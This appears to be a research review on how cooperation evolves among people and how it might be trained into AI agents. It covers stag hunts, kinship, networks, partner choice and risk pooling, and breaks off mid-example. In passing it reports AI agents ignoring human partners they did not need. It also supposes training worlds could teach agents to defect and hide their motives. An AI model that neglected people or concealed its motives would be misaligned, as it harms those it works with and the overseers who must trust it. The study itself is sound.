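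People act on their estimate of the stake, which may be wrong. Stewart and colleagues model someone who knows only which group a stranger belongs to. Suppose the true stake is one half in some members of the group and minus one half in the others. By their formula, someone who thinks that fewer than one in six members are of the first kind will give up 1 to make any member lose 3, including those whose success they would have benefited from. Judging people individually can prevent this, but it takes time and effort.

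### The interdependence hypothesis

Tomasello and colleagues argue that human cooperation began with people who needed each other to get food. In their account, a cooler and drier climate about 2 million years ago, along with competition from ground-living monkeys for plant food, may have pushed early humans towards scavenging large carcasses. It took several people to keep other carnivores away. Perhaps 800,000 years ago, scavenging turned into active hunting and gathering in pairs or small parties. By then people could not survive without partners, so they had a stake in their partners' welfare outside the hunt too. They also chose whom to work with, and avoided those who hogged the food or left the work to others.

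Tomasello and colleagues model this step as a stag hunt. Hunters had to divide the meat without fighting and be confident that the others would come. As long as a hunt needed everyone, nobody could gain by staying behind, because there would be no meat to share.

The second step came as populations grew and groups competed, probably when modern humans appeared. People now had to cooperate with group members they did not know. Shared customs helped them recognise who belonged, and the habit of avoiding bad partners developed into social norms that the whole group enforced. Defending the group and its resources became a joint task, so people came to depend on the group as a whole.

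Most of the evidence concerns the first step and comes from comparing young children with chimpanzees. In one experiment, pairs of chimpanzees could reach a platform of food only by pulling both ends of a rope at once. They often succeeded when the food was in two piles, but when it was in one, the dominant animal often took everything, and over repeated trials the pair stopped cooperating. Pairs of three-year-olds worked together readily in both arrangements.

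Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello compared children and chimpanzees in 2011. Three-year-olds shared rewards more equally after working together to get them than after working side by side or doing no work. The chimpanzees seldom let a partner take food, whether or not they had worked together. General generosity would not explain the children's behavior, because their sharing depended on how they had obtained the rewards. The experiment cannot show when the difference between the species evolved, or whether foraging caused it. The children had also spent three years among adults who share, and may have learned the behavior from them.

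Chimpanzees can cooperate in a stag hunt. Experimenters gave each animal a poor food that it would lose by leaving, then offered a better food that took two to obtain. When a partner was present, the chimpanzees went for the better food 90 per cent of the time, without checking what the partner was doing. Tomasello and colleagues think such optimism works for chimpanzees because they lose little when a monkey hunt fails. As human hunters gave up more to hunt together, they would have needed to be surer of each other, which would have favoured those who could communicate and make commitments.

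In responses published alongside the paper, Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees, and the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes both doubted that chimpanzee hunting is a stag hunt, because the figs are still there if the hunt fails. Gilby thinks each male hunts for himself and happens to make the others more likely to succeed. Hawkes added that the paper barely described the choices facing early humans, and that scavenged bone marrow, like figs, stays where it is. She also noted that children are eager to engage with others long before they can forage, which suggests that this eagerness arose from shared childcare.

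In their reply, Tomasello and colleagues said they meant the stag hunt as a metaphor, and that the "hare" could be energy, safety or time for mating. They gave the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia as a present-day example, because a joint hunt brings in more food than fishing alone but is riskier. As for the children, they argued that a trait useful in adults can start to develop early. The reply answers the complaint about figs but makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any activity means giving up something that could count as a hare.

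The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepted the main argument but thought that free riding must have been a problem from the start. Even in a small party, nobody wants to stand closest to the leopard. A hunt that needs everyone is also fragile. If it takes three people, and each does their part successfully 90 per cent of the time, the hunt succeeds 73 per cent of the time. With a fourth person, and any three enough, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. But if a successful hunt gives everyone a share worth 3 whether or not they took part, the fourth person adds only 0.66 to their own expected meal by joining, less than the 1 they could get by catching a hare instead. In the party of three, joining adds 2.19. A developer who adds spare agents to make a team more reliable creates the same incentive to free ride.

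### Ways of making AI agents depend on each other

Developers often give all the agents in a team the same reward. Under Roberts's rule, each agent then has a stake of 1, and helping benefits the helper whenever b exceeds c. But a shared reward does not mean that the agents need each other. One agent may be able to do the whole job alone, and an agent that does nothing still receives the reward for its partner's work.

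A developer can also set a task that no agent can finish alone. Each agent then has a reason to take part and to make sure its partner does too. But once the task is over, neither agent has any further reason to keep the other functioning.

To reproduce the stake that Roberts described, a developer would have to make agents need their partners later. Partners must be able to starve, break down or leave, and help must prevent this. The helper must still be in the same episode when losing its partner would reduce its reward, and the discount factor must be high enough for that later loss to affect its behavior. Homeostatic coupling creates dependence more directly, by making one agent's internal state worsen when its partner's does.

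Since 2020, when Nisioti and Moulin-Frier pointed out the field's focus on social dilemmas, some researchers have turned to stag hunts. Geng and colleagues included them in their work on learning, and *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller et al., 2026) simulated populations of 200,000 agents that met in random pairs. Agents that took account of how their partners would learn promoted cooperation in the stag hunt but delayed it in Hawk-Dove. These examples show that researchers no longer neglect stag hunts entirely, but not how far the field's focus has shifted. Both also use simple matrix games, in which agents don't need a partner to survive.

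### What agents learn about partners they need

Much research on teamwork between people and AI uses *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup and serve it for a joint score. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a high score means that the cooks are cooperating, using agents from four training methods. Each method produces a varied population of partners, then trains an agent to play with them for the joint score.

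In one kitchen, each player could reach only some of what the team needed, so the players had to pass things across a counter. In the other, either player could make soup alone, but passing onions across the counter was faster if the partner picked them up. The second kitchen resembles a stag hunt, where working alone is like hunting hare because it doesn't require the partner's help.

The researchers counted how often one player's action enabled a later action by the other. A handover counted as useful only if the object ended up in a finished soup and the players had not just passed it back and forth. They recruited 36 students, 5 for a pilot and 31 for the main study. The ranges below cover the four kinds of agent when paired with people.

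| | Cooperation optional | Cooperation required |
|---|---|---|
| Useful handovers per game, on average | 0.9 to 1.9 | 7.1 to 12.1 |
| Human attempts to cooperate that the agent ignored | 70 to 98% | 37 to 41% |
| Correlation between score and useful handovers | 0.19 | 0.81 |

When cooperation was optional, people kept offering onions, but the agents mostly left them on the counter. When paired with a scripted partner that only offered onions, two of the four agents ignored every offer, and their teams scored nothing. Biswas and colleagues think agents rarely try the cooperative strategy during training because they first find a solo strategy that works.

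In the other kitchen, each of the four agents averaged about one useful handover for every five points, presumably because each soup needs a fixed number of items to cross the counter. Score and handovers are bound to rise together in such a layout, so their high correlation is less informative than it looks. The fall in ignored offers is better evidence that agents respond to people they need, although even then the agents ignored more than a third of offers.

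In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for useful handovers to the training reward. Agents trained with three of the methods made more useful handovers over 5 million steps, with about the same task score. The bonus got these agents to work together, but because the developer rewarded each useful handover, the experiment does not show that agents would work together out of need.

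*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied what an agent learns about its partner's abilities. The agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, and it trained only on the shared score in *Overcooked*. Its partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and how quickly they served soup. The agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did, so it could benefit from knowing what the partner was good at.

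To test whether the agent's memory held information about its partner, the team trained simple linear decoders to predict the partner's speed from that memory, using 46 partners in five kitchens. The decoders did no better than chance at the start of a game and improved as the agent observed its partner. They did best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. Agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs held less information about the partner in memory than agents that had trained with only one partner.

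All of these agents shared a reward with their partners, so sharing a reward was not enough to make them learn much about those partners. They learned more when the knowledge could change what they did. They learned how fast the partner worked, which is useful for assigning jobs but does not show whether the agent would help a partner in trouble. Partners could not get into trouble in this environment.

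The team also replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step game with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs. In another experiment, agents trained with varied partners learned to work with different partners even when they could not see them. They delivered 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

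### Softmax and "organic alignment"

Softmax, a research lab co-founded by Emmett Shear, has made mutual dependence central to its plan for aligning AI with people. Its *Align to flourish* (2025) describes "organic alignment" as a process in which individuals who depend on one another come to share a deeper goal, the flourishing of their group. The main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different work but both keep the organism alive. Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, its term for training an AI to obey a person or a set of rules. That approach fails if the person or the rules are wrong, which Softmax argues becomes more likely as the AI grows more capable than whoever is in charge.

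Softmax plans to train agents in simple game worlds until small groups can align with each other. Those groups would then act as larger agents and learn to form groups of their own. Softmax hopes that repeating this process will produce agents that can align with humans in the same way.

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* presents the first of these games, *Cogs vs Clips*. Agents on an asteroid gather resources, manage their energy and run machines while a hostile swarm takes over their facilities. No agent can do all this alone, and teammates share one reward, the team's score. They can communicate only through movement and a few visual symbols. Softmax assigns agents to teams at random and measures which agents make their teams do better. Because the teams keep changing, an agent needs good teammates but has little reason to value any particular one.

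By autumn 2026, Softmax also offered a platform of competitive leagues in which people enter their own AI agents. In one game, a version of Cards Against Humanity, four language models compete to be funniest. The games involve plenty of social interaction, but only some make the players depend on one another.

In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) proposed a training method for Softmax called reinforcement learning from social evolution. The essay starts from an online poll in which everyone who presses red survives, while those who press blue survive only if more than half of all players press blue. Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, but warns that small changes in wording altered the answers. The poll is also a poor test of cooperation, because everyone survives if everyone presses red. In a stag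 hunt, by contrast, everyone does worse if they all play safe than if they all cooperate.

Agarwal compares social reasoning to programming. Language models learned to code from text but became much better once they trained on problems where a computer could check the answer. Agarwal expects social reasoning to improve similarly if models train in worlds where agents have to bargain, form coalitions, keep a reputation and repair broken trust, and are rewarded for cooperation that lasts even when they have incentives to break it. That reward is hard to define. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but Agarwal offers no comparable check for whether agents have cooperated well. Agarwal also concedes that such worlds could teach agents to defect and hide their motives.

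The essay reports no training results. Softmax's *Essays and research* list, which runs to October 2026, consists of essays, and none of their titles indicates an experiment. Softmax's case therefore rests mainly on analogy. The analogy with the body has a weakness, because nearly all the cells in a body are copies of a single fertilised egg. Their relatedness is close to 1, so Hamilton's rule explains most of their cooperation without any learned shared goal. People in a company or a tribe are a closer match for AI agents and humans, but they come into conflict far more often than cells do.

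Roberts's rule suggests a more serious problem. An agent has a stake in others only as long as it needs them, and an AI system may need people less as it becomes more capable. In *Overcooked*, agents mostly ignored people whose help they didn't need. Softmax objects that obedience breaks down as AI grows more capable, but dependence on humans could break down for the same reason. Softmax would have to answer that agents come to value the group for its own sake, which Roberts's rule doesn't guarantee.

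### Partners that can be replaced

Stewart and colleagues note that dependence is more likely to sustain helping when partners are harder to replace, either because alternatives are scarce or because long relationships yield more than new ones.

In a stag hunt, the value of saving a partner depends on how quickly that partner can be replaced. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each per round by hunting together, while an agent alone earns 1 from hares. An agent without a partner therefore earns 2 points less per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing the partner permanently means losing 18 points at present value, so the agent gains by giving up anything less than that to save its partner. If a replacement arrives after two missed rounds, the loss is 1.8 + 1.62, or about 3.4 points. If the environment supplies a new partner before the next round, the agent loses nothing, and any points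 it gives up to save the old one are wasted.

Most training environments are close to the last case because they reset when an episode ends and bring back every agent that failed. Outside training, an operator can often restore an AI agent from a saved copy with the same skills, which human foragers could never do for each other. The copy may lack the original's memory of working with a partner, and that shared history could make a particular partner worth keeping, but operators can copy memories too. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent adapts faster to a familiar partner if it starts with the memory from an earlier game. If it does, knowledge of a partner could also pass from one agent to another.

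A developer could create a real need for a particular partner by making replacements slow to arrive, letting pairs develop skills that work only between them, and ruling out backups throughout a long episode. Agents trained this way might learn to protect their partners. But if they had learned to do so only when it served their own interests, they would stop as soon as they discovered a backup.

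## Group size, population structure and who meets whom

An agent has little reason to protect any one partner when partners are easy to replace. But being able to replace a partner can also help cooperation, because cooperators who leave defectors tend to end up with each other. This assortment can also come from living among relatives or dealing with the same few neighbours.

### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

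Suppose every member of a large population either always cooperates or always defects, and plays the donation game once with each partner. Let p be the share of cooperators among the partners of cooperators, and q their share among the partners of defectors. A cooperator then earns pb − c per game on average and a defector earns qb, so cooperators do better when

(p − q)b > c.

If partners meet at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, and cooperators do worse. But suppose cooperators meet each other in 70 per cent of their games, and defectors meet cooperators in 30 per cent of theirs. If cooperating gives the partner 3 points and takes 1 from the cooperator, cooperators then average 1.1 points per game and defectors 0.9.

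This is Hamilton's rule, rb > c, in its general form, with r equal to p − q. The calculation uses only how often cooperators meet, so it applies whether kinship or something else brings them together. Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021) remark in *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* that, in many models meant to explain cooperation without kin selection, researchers have unwittingly rediscovered relatedness.

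A stake in a partner raises what an individual gains by helping. Under assortment, cooperators do better on average only because they have more cooperative partners, and each would still earn 1 point more by defecting against those same partners. Natural selection can favour cooperation here because cooperators do better on average than defectors. But a reinforcement learner learns by comparing the rewards from its own actions, so it learns to defect if its partners stay the same whatever it does. A developer can avoid this by copying the more successful agents, as selection does, or by making an agent's future partners depend on its behaviour.

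### Cooperation on networks

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), worked out how much assortment a network produces when successful individuals are copied locally. Each individual has d neighbours. A cooperator pays c for every one of them, and each receives b. From time to time a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with better odds for those who have earned more. Selection then favours cooperation if

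b/c > d.

Suppose everyone has d neighbours, and a cooperator loses c points for each neighbour it helps, while that neighbour gains b. A cooperator and a defector live on either side of an empty place. Because offspring settle next to their parents, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other d − 1 neighbours than the defector has. It therefore receives an extra b, but loses dc by helping all its neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator is 1 point ahead if everyone has two neighbours and 1 point behind if everyone has four.

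The rule assumes that the network never changes, that the population is much larger than d, and that the game has only a small effect on who reproduces. Under the rule, selection "favours" cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a mutant with no effect on reproduction. Such a mutant takes over a population of 100 only one time in 100, so a favoured cooperator can still fail nearly every time. In simulations, a ratio above d was necessary but not always sufficient, especially on networks where some individuals had many more neighbours than others.

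The order of events matters even more. If individuals occasionally choose between keeping their strategy and imitating a neighbour, b/c has to exceed d + 2, so even two neighbours are too many when b = 3. If a successful individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because the two competitors are neighbours. The defector therefore also benefits from the cooperator it may replace, which cancels out the advantage the cooperator gets from its extra cooperating neighbour.

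A developer who trains a population of agents and occasionally overwrites some with copies of others must decide whether to select the agent to replace first, or the agent to copy. Removing a random agent and letting its neighbours compete for the slot can favour cooperation, but picking a high scorer and copying it over one of its neighbours cannot, even though the two procedures look similar in code. The network does not favour cooperation in this way if agents are never copied. Geng and colleagues find that when agents on a network learn from their own rewards, defection is the only stable outcome of a one-shot group dilemma.

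Few people have only two neighbours, but Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that most of a person's ties are weak, so the number of ties that matter may be small. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) later extended the theory to ties of unequal strength by replacing the number of neighbours, d, with an "effective degree".

### Why larger groups are harder

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1988 that direct reciprocity is much harder to evolve in large groups than in pairs. When a player responds to defection by no longer cooperating, this hurts only the defector in a pair, but in a group it also hurts everyone who cooperated and may lead them to stop as well.

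If reciprocators cooperate only after rounds in which everyone else did, a single lapse ends cooperation. When each member lapses 5 per cent of the time, a pair gets through a round without a lapse about 90 per cent of the time, a group of ten 60 per cent, and a group of thirty 21 per cent. If reciprocators instead tolerate a few defectors, an individual gains by being one of them. Strict reciprocity also has trouble getting started. If a tenth of the population are reciprocators and groups form at random, a reciprocator in a pair has a one-in-ten chance of meeting another, but in a group of five the chance that the other four are all reciprocators is one in 10,000.

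Group cooperation is more stable when defection damages something everyone uses. Geng and colleagues studied a game in which each of k members can put a point into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among all of them. The multiplier is m_A when the pot is in a good state and m_B, a smaller number, when it is degraded. The chance that a good pot degrades equals the share of members who defected, and a degraded pot recovers only after a round in which everyone contributes. Contributing in both states is stable for reinforcement learners if

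k < m_A + γ(m_A − m_B),

provided that γ(m_A − m_B) is at least 1. With multipliers of 3 and 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 3 + 0.9 × 1.5, or 4.35, so a group of four can sustain cooperation and a group of five cannot.

In a group of four, a member who keeps a point saves 1 but loses the 0.75 it would have got back, a gain of 0.25. Keeping the point also creates a one-in-four chance that the pot degrades, in which case each member loses 1.5 points in the next round, worth 1.35 now. The expected loss is about 0.34, so contributing is better. In a group of five, the gain from defecting rises to 0.4 and the expected loss falls to 0.27, so defecting is better. Giving more weight to future rounds hardly helps, since even at a discount factor of 1 the group size limit for cooperation would be only 4.5. A developer who wants larger groups to cooperate in this game has to make contributions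 more productive or make degradation cause a larger loss.

### Who lived with whom

Living foragers camp in groups much larger than these limits. Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, analysed 32 foraging societies with 5,067 people. The average person lived in a band of 28.2 adults. Either sex could stay or move away, and adult brothers and sisters often lived together, but most members of a band were not genetically related. If 28 people played the common-pot game, with degradation halving the multiplier and a discount factor of 0.9, each point contributed would have to produce more than 19 points.

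Dyble and colleagues recorded the family trees of the Palanan Agta, foragers in the northern Philippines who also do some farm work. The 271 adults in their sample had an average relatedness of 0.074 to their adult campmates, close to the mean of 0.080 across 34 forager populations. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping someone related by 0.08 only if the recipient gains more than 12.5 times what the helper gives up. Among meerkats, which help raise each other's young and have an average relatedness of 0.34, a threefold gain is just enough.

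Relatedness across a camp is therefore far too low to explain general cooperation in the donation game with b = 3. Counting in-laws raises the average somewhat, because helping a sister's husband may benefit her children. When Dyble and colleagues included such interests, the average rose to 0.154, but b would still have to exceed 6.5. The camp average can understate the role of kinship, though, because the Agta share most small food items within clusters of closely related households. Relatedness was lower in larger camps, so if many Pleistocene people lived in the large settlements that Singh and Glowacki propose, kinship would explain even less.

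Cooperative people can also cluster without being relatives. Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers*, visited 17 camps of the Hadza in Tanzania and had 205 adults choose how many sticks of honey to keep and how many to donate to a common pot. Donations varied more between camps, and less within them, than when the researchers reshuffled them at random. The team also asked people whom they wanted to live with next and let them give honey to campmates of their choice. For each extra stick a person donated to the pot, each person they wanted to live with donated 0.13 more, and each person they gave honey to donated 0.21 more.

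Those two numbers correspond roughly to r in the general form of Hamilton's rule, because they measure how much partners' generosity rises with one's own. Taken at face value, they imply that cooperation is favored only when the benefit exceeds about eight and five times the cost, respectively. The comparison is rough because the common pot was not an exchange between friends, but it suggests that the Hadza's assortment was real but too weak to sustain cooperation on its own in a donation game with b = 3.

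Apicella and colleagues could not tell why Hadza who donated similar amounts were clustered in the social network. Cooperators may choose each other, or people may become more like their friends. Generous people were no more popular than others, so a general preference for generous people does not explain the clustering. Kinship alone does not explain it either, because closeness in the network predicted similar donations about as well as relatedness did.

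### Leaving a partner

Forager camps often change membership. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) describes how friendships join unrelated households into temporary camps. Among the Agta, camp stability between visits averaged 0.51 on a scale where 0 is complete turnover and 1 is no change. People who can move can also leave a partner who cheats them.

*Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes simulations of a strategy called Walk Away, which always cooperates but leaves after its partner defects. It beat every other strategy in the simulations, including tit-for-tat, although it never retaliates and cannot tell in advance who will defect. Pairs of cooperators stay together while defectors keep losing their partners, so assortment develops without anyone looking for cooperators. Defectors did better only when new partners were easy to find.

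In the donation game, a defector's score depends on how quickly it finds new partners. If cooperating gives the partner 3 points (b = 3) and takes 1 from the cooperator (c = 1), two cooperators who stay together earn 2 points each per round. A defector gets 3 points from a cooperator, who then leaves. If the defector always finds another cooperator at once, it earns 3 points every round. If it spends one round alone between partners, it averages 1.5 points per round, which is less than the cooperators earn.

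Unlike a fixed network, partner choice can also teach cooperation to a learner that only compares its own actions, because it loses its partner if it defects. If it then spends one round without a partner, cooperating is better when the discount factor is above one half. If the training environment immediately assigns a new partner to anyone who has been left, as many matching systems would, losing a partner no longer deters defection. Partners must also stay together unless one chooses to leave, since otherwise a cooperator has no lasting partnership to protect.

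### Competition between groups

Many people treat members of their own group better than outsiders. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated evolution to test whether repeated interaction or competition between groups could explain this. Players could give any part of an endowment to a partner, who received double the amount and could then give something back, which was also doubled. A strategy specified the first gift and how each later gift depended on the partner's last one.

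Repeated interaction alone did not sustain cooperation, even with 1,000 rounds per pair. Strategies that started generously and returned more than they received spread at first. Once everybody gave nearly everything, there was little room to return more, so selection hardly favoured one degree of generosity over another. Random drift moved the population towards versions of these strategies that others could exploit. A strategy that Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity then invaded. It returns more than it received if a partner gives little, and less if a partner gives a lot. Strategies that always return less than they receive soon replaced it, and cooperation collapsed.

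This result seriously challenges explanations based on direct reciprocity, especially because the players met in pairs, the easiest case for reciprocity. But it depends on players being able to give any amount. The thresholds for tit-for-tat's relatives came from games where a player either cooperates or defects, so no one could give slightly less than their partner did. Agents that bargain over prices or quantities can do that, but no experiment here shows whether cooperation between reinforcement learners would collapse in the same way.

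Competition between groups alone also failed to produce cooperation in most simulations. It worked only if few people moved between groups, the richer group almost always won, and groups competed before people could migrate and take the gains of cooperation with them. When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated interaction with group competition, cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions. Repeated interaction produced cooperation that was easily upset, and competition kept groups from drifting away from it. The groups did not have to differ much, as only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies was between groups.

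The strategies that evolved were generous towards the player's own group and stingy towards others. The team found the same pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka of Papua New Guinea, who played the game once. People made large first gifts to partners from their own group and returned more than they received, but they made small first gifts to outsiders and returned less. The match is impressive because the model predicted both the generosity and the stinginess, but present-day customs could also produce this pattern, and two groups are a small sample.

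People also cooperate more in direct response to competition between groups, without any evolution. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (2008) found that competition sharply raised contributions within groups, even though the experimenters formed new groups every round. Contributing helped a person's group win, so competition brought individual and group interests closer.

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* tested the combination on three small models in tournaments with two teams of three players. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

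| Model | Repeated play only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, the combination also produced the most cooperation on the first move against an opponent whose identity was hidden. But the conditions also differed in what agents were told to maximise, which was their own score in the first, their team's score in the second, and both in the third. Agents in the second condition played only against the other team, while those in the third played against teammates too. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Most of the extra cooperation occurred between teammates, so much of the increase may come from agents following an instruction to help their team.

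### Rewards based on artificial genes

Developers can also imitate kinship in the reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a string of artificial genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by the share of genes they had in common. In one experiment, 64 agents with six genes each played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against all the others. The agents could not see each other's genes, but they could recognise individual opponents and learned a separate response to each. They learned to cooperate when the shared fraction exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the reward left out the partner's payoff, they all defected.

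The weighting gives each agent a stake in the rewards of its relatives, so learners respond to relatedness without any agent being copied. The result is close to a check that the algorithm maximises the reward it was given. The measure of kinship is also looser than Hamilton's r, which counts only sharing beyond what is usual in the population. Each gene had two variants, so two agents picked at random share half their genes on average. Hamilton's r would be zero for such a pair, but here they have as much reason to help each other as full siblings. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent should cooperate with 41 of the 63 others.

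In a second experiment, agents could not recognise each other and had to treat all partners alike. Rosseau and colleagues divided them into eight communities, each made up of agents with identical genes, and kept the average number of links at nine. Agents cooperated more when more of their links were within their own community. Some cooperated even without the gene-based reward. Defection always gave those agents a higher reward, but they may have explored too little to discover this, as in Geng and colleagues' one-shot game.

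Metta AI, an open-source training world that Softmax employees use, applies the same idea to a richer setting. Agents gather resources, manage energy and can attack each other, and they share rewards according to kinship scores that range from close kin to strangers. The aim is for agents to learn to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers, but the project's description includes no results. Even if the project succeeds, competing with strangers is an odd thing to teach a system that will mostly deal with people and agents outside its simulated kin group.

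### One trained agent among four untrained ones

Cooperation can also spread through conversation, much as the Hadza may have influenced their friends. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the Red-Black Game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, team members argue in turn for a choice and then vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. A team that defects alone gains 6, and the other loses 6. The stakes are tripled in round 5, five times as high in round 8 and ten times as high in round 10.

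Researchers used a larger model, Kimi-K2, to write cooperative arguments for thousands of games. They kept examples that appealed to the common good regardless of what the opponent had done, and trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on them. A team of five untrained copies cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. With one trained agent in the team, the rate rose to 62.2 per cent in scenarios that had not appeared in training, and with five it reached 95.6 per cent.

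One vote cannot decide a majority among five, so the agent had to persuade at least two others. To separate the effect of its vote from that of its arguments, the team let it make a recommendation without reasons. Cooperation then fell to 38 per cent, so the arguments accounted for most of the increase. A control agent trained on general reasoning problems raised cooperation to 41 per cent. This suggests some of the increase came from adding any fine-tuned agent, although adding more control agents did not raise it further.

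A single trained Qwen agent also raised cooperation in teams of Llama agents from about 65 to 92 per cent, while teams of Mistral agents responded less consistently. When Hsing and colleagues removed a single trained agent from cooperating teams, the cooperation rate fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent. This was still far above the rate for untrained teams, possibly because the remaining agents could see the outcome of the previous round. An agent trained to argue for defection was just as persuasive, and cut cooperation among Llama agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

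Larger teams were easier to persuade. With one trained agent, teams of ten or fifteen cooperated in 98 to 100 per cent of rounds, while teams of five cooperated in 36 per cent in one scenario and 80 per cent in another. Every argument reached the whole team, and members it convinced could repeat it. This is consistent with the limits on group size in the common-pot game, because the Red-Black Game always has two sides, and a larger team adds voters without making each side's contribution less worthwhile. In Sugarscape, a simulated trading world where agents could talk only in pairs, dealings among the untrained agents improved only once half the population was trained.

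### Copies of one model

Developers often run many copies of one model together. Under Hamilton's rule, these copies resemble perfect relatives. A model that always cooperates meets only cooperators among its copies, and one that always defects meets only defectors, so p − q is 1 and cooperation does better whenever b exceeds c. If a developer has each candidate model play the donation game against itself and keeps the higher scorer, the cooperator is kept because it scores 2 points and the defector scores 0.

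Copies of the same model can still defect against each other. The five untrained Qwen agents in the Red-Black Game were identical, as were all the players within each tournament on Qwen3, Phi-4 or Cogito, and they often defected. Training against copies may not change this, because defecting still earns 1 point more if the algorithm rewards each copy for its own payoff and treats the other's move as given. To favour cooperation, the developer has to select whole models by how their teams perform, or give the copies a shared reward. Even then, some conflict may return as copies diverge through further training. Aktipis notes that bodies need several layers of defence against cheating cells, although nearly all their cells are genetically alike.

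Cooperation among copies is also a poor test of how a model will treat strangers. A model trained only with copies of itself could learn to cooperate with everyone, or only with agents that write and act as it does. Both rules earn the same reward in training because the model meets nobody else. When paired with a defector from another developer, a model following the first rule loses a point per round in the donation game. A model following the second avoids that loss but may also refuse to cooperate with an unfamiliar agent that would have cooperated. A developer can tell which rule a model learned by testing it with cooperative partners from other model families. Adding such partners to training would also remove the advantage of perfect assortment, so the environment would need another way to favor cooperation, such as repeated meetings or partners who can leave.

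## Scarcity, changing environments and shared risk

Uncertain returns give people another reason to cooperate. A hunter who kills a large animal has more meat than one family can eat before it spoils, while a neighbour who caught nothing may go hungry. Sharing the meat helps the neighbour much more than it hurts the hunter, and next week their positions may be reversed.

Aktipis includes need in the rule for helping a partner in whom one has a stake. If the receiver needs the food d times as much as the giver does, giving is worthwhile when the giver's stake in the receiver exceeds 1/d. Kinship among campmates is too weak to favour help that is worth only three times as much to the receiver as to the giver, but it may be strong enough to favour giving the last few kilos of a carcass to a neighbour who has nothing to eat.

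### How much risk a pool removes

Suppose n hunters put their catches together each day and take equal shares. Their average meal stays the same, but it varies less. Let σ² be the variance of one hunter's catch and ρ the correlation between any two hunters' catches. If one hunter's luck has nothing to do with another's, ρ is 0, and if they always succeed and fail together, it is 1. The total catch has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Each share is 1/n of the total, so its variance is that amount divided by n². Pooling therefore leaves each hunter with the fraction

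(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

of the original variance.

| Hunters in the pool | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| 30 | 3% | 23% | 81% |

The fraction never falls below ρ, however many hunters join. The first few partners provide most of the benefit, which fits the prediction in *The Behavioral Ecology of Food Sharing among North Siberian Foragers* that people will buffer risk in fairly small pools of regular cooperators.

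If six hunters pool their catch and each fails on 60 per cent of days, independently of the others, all six fail on only about 5 per cent of days. Pooling helps much less when success is rare. Hadza hunters kill large game on about 4 per cent of their outings. At that rate, six hunters would all come home without large game on 78 per cent of days, so they need other food as well.

Hunters who pool their food are still tempted to defect, because a successful hunter would eat better today by keeping everything. Pooling therefore depends on hunters being in the group later, when they have bad luck, or on their having a stake in each other's welfare. Uncertainty makes cooperation easier to sustain by raising the benefit b relative to the cost c.

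### Copies that fail together

Copies of one AI model are poorly suited to insuring one another. Suppose six copies earn computing time by completing tasks and share what they earn. If they tend to fail on the same tasks, there is little to share just when they all need it. When the correlation between their earnings is 0.8, pooling removes only 17 per cent of the variance, and adding more copies barely helps. Giving the copies different jobs would lower the correlation, but a weakness they all have could still stop them all at once. A developer who wants pooling to reduce risk would do better to mix models from different families.

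Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a case in which copies failed together. Six agents each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's savings with probability p. Each agent's equal share of the target was 2 units per round.

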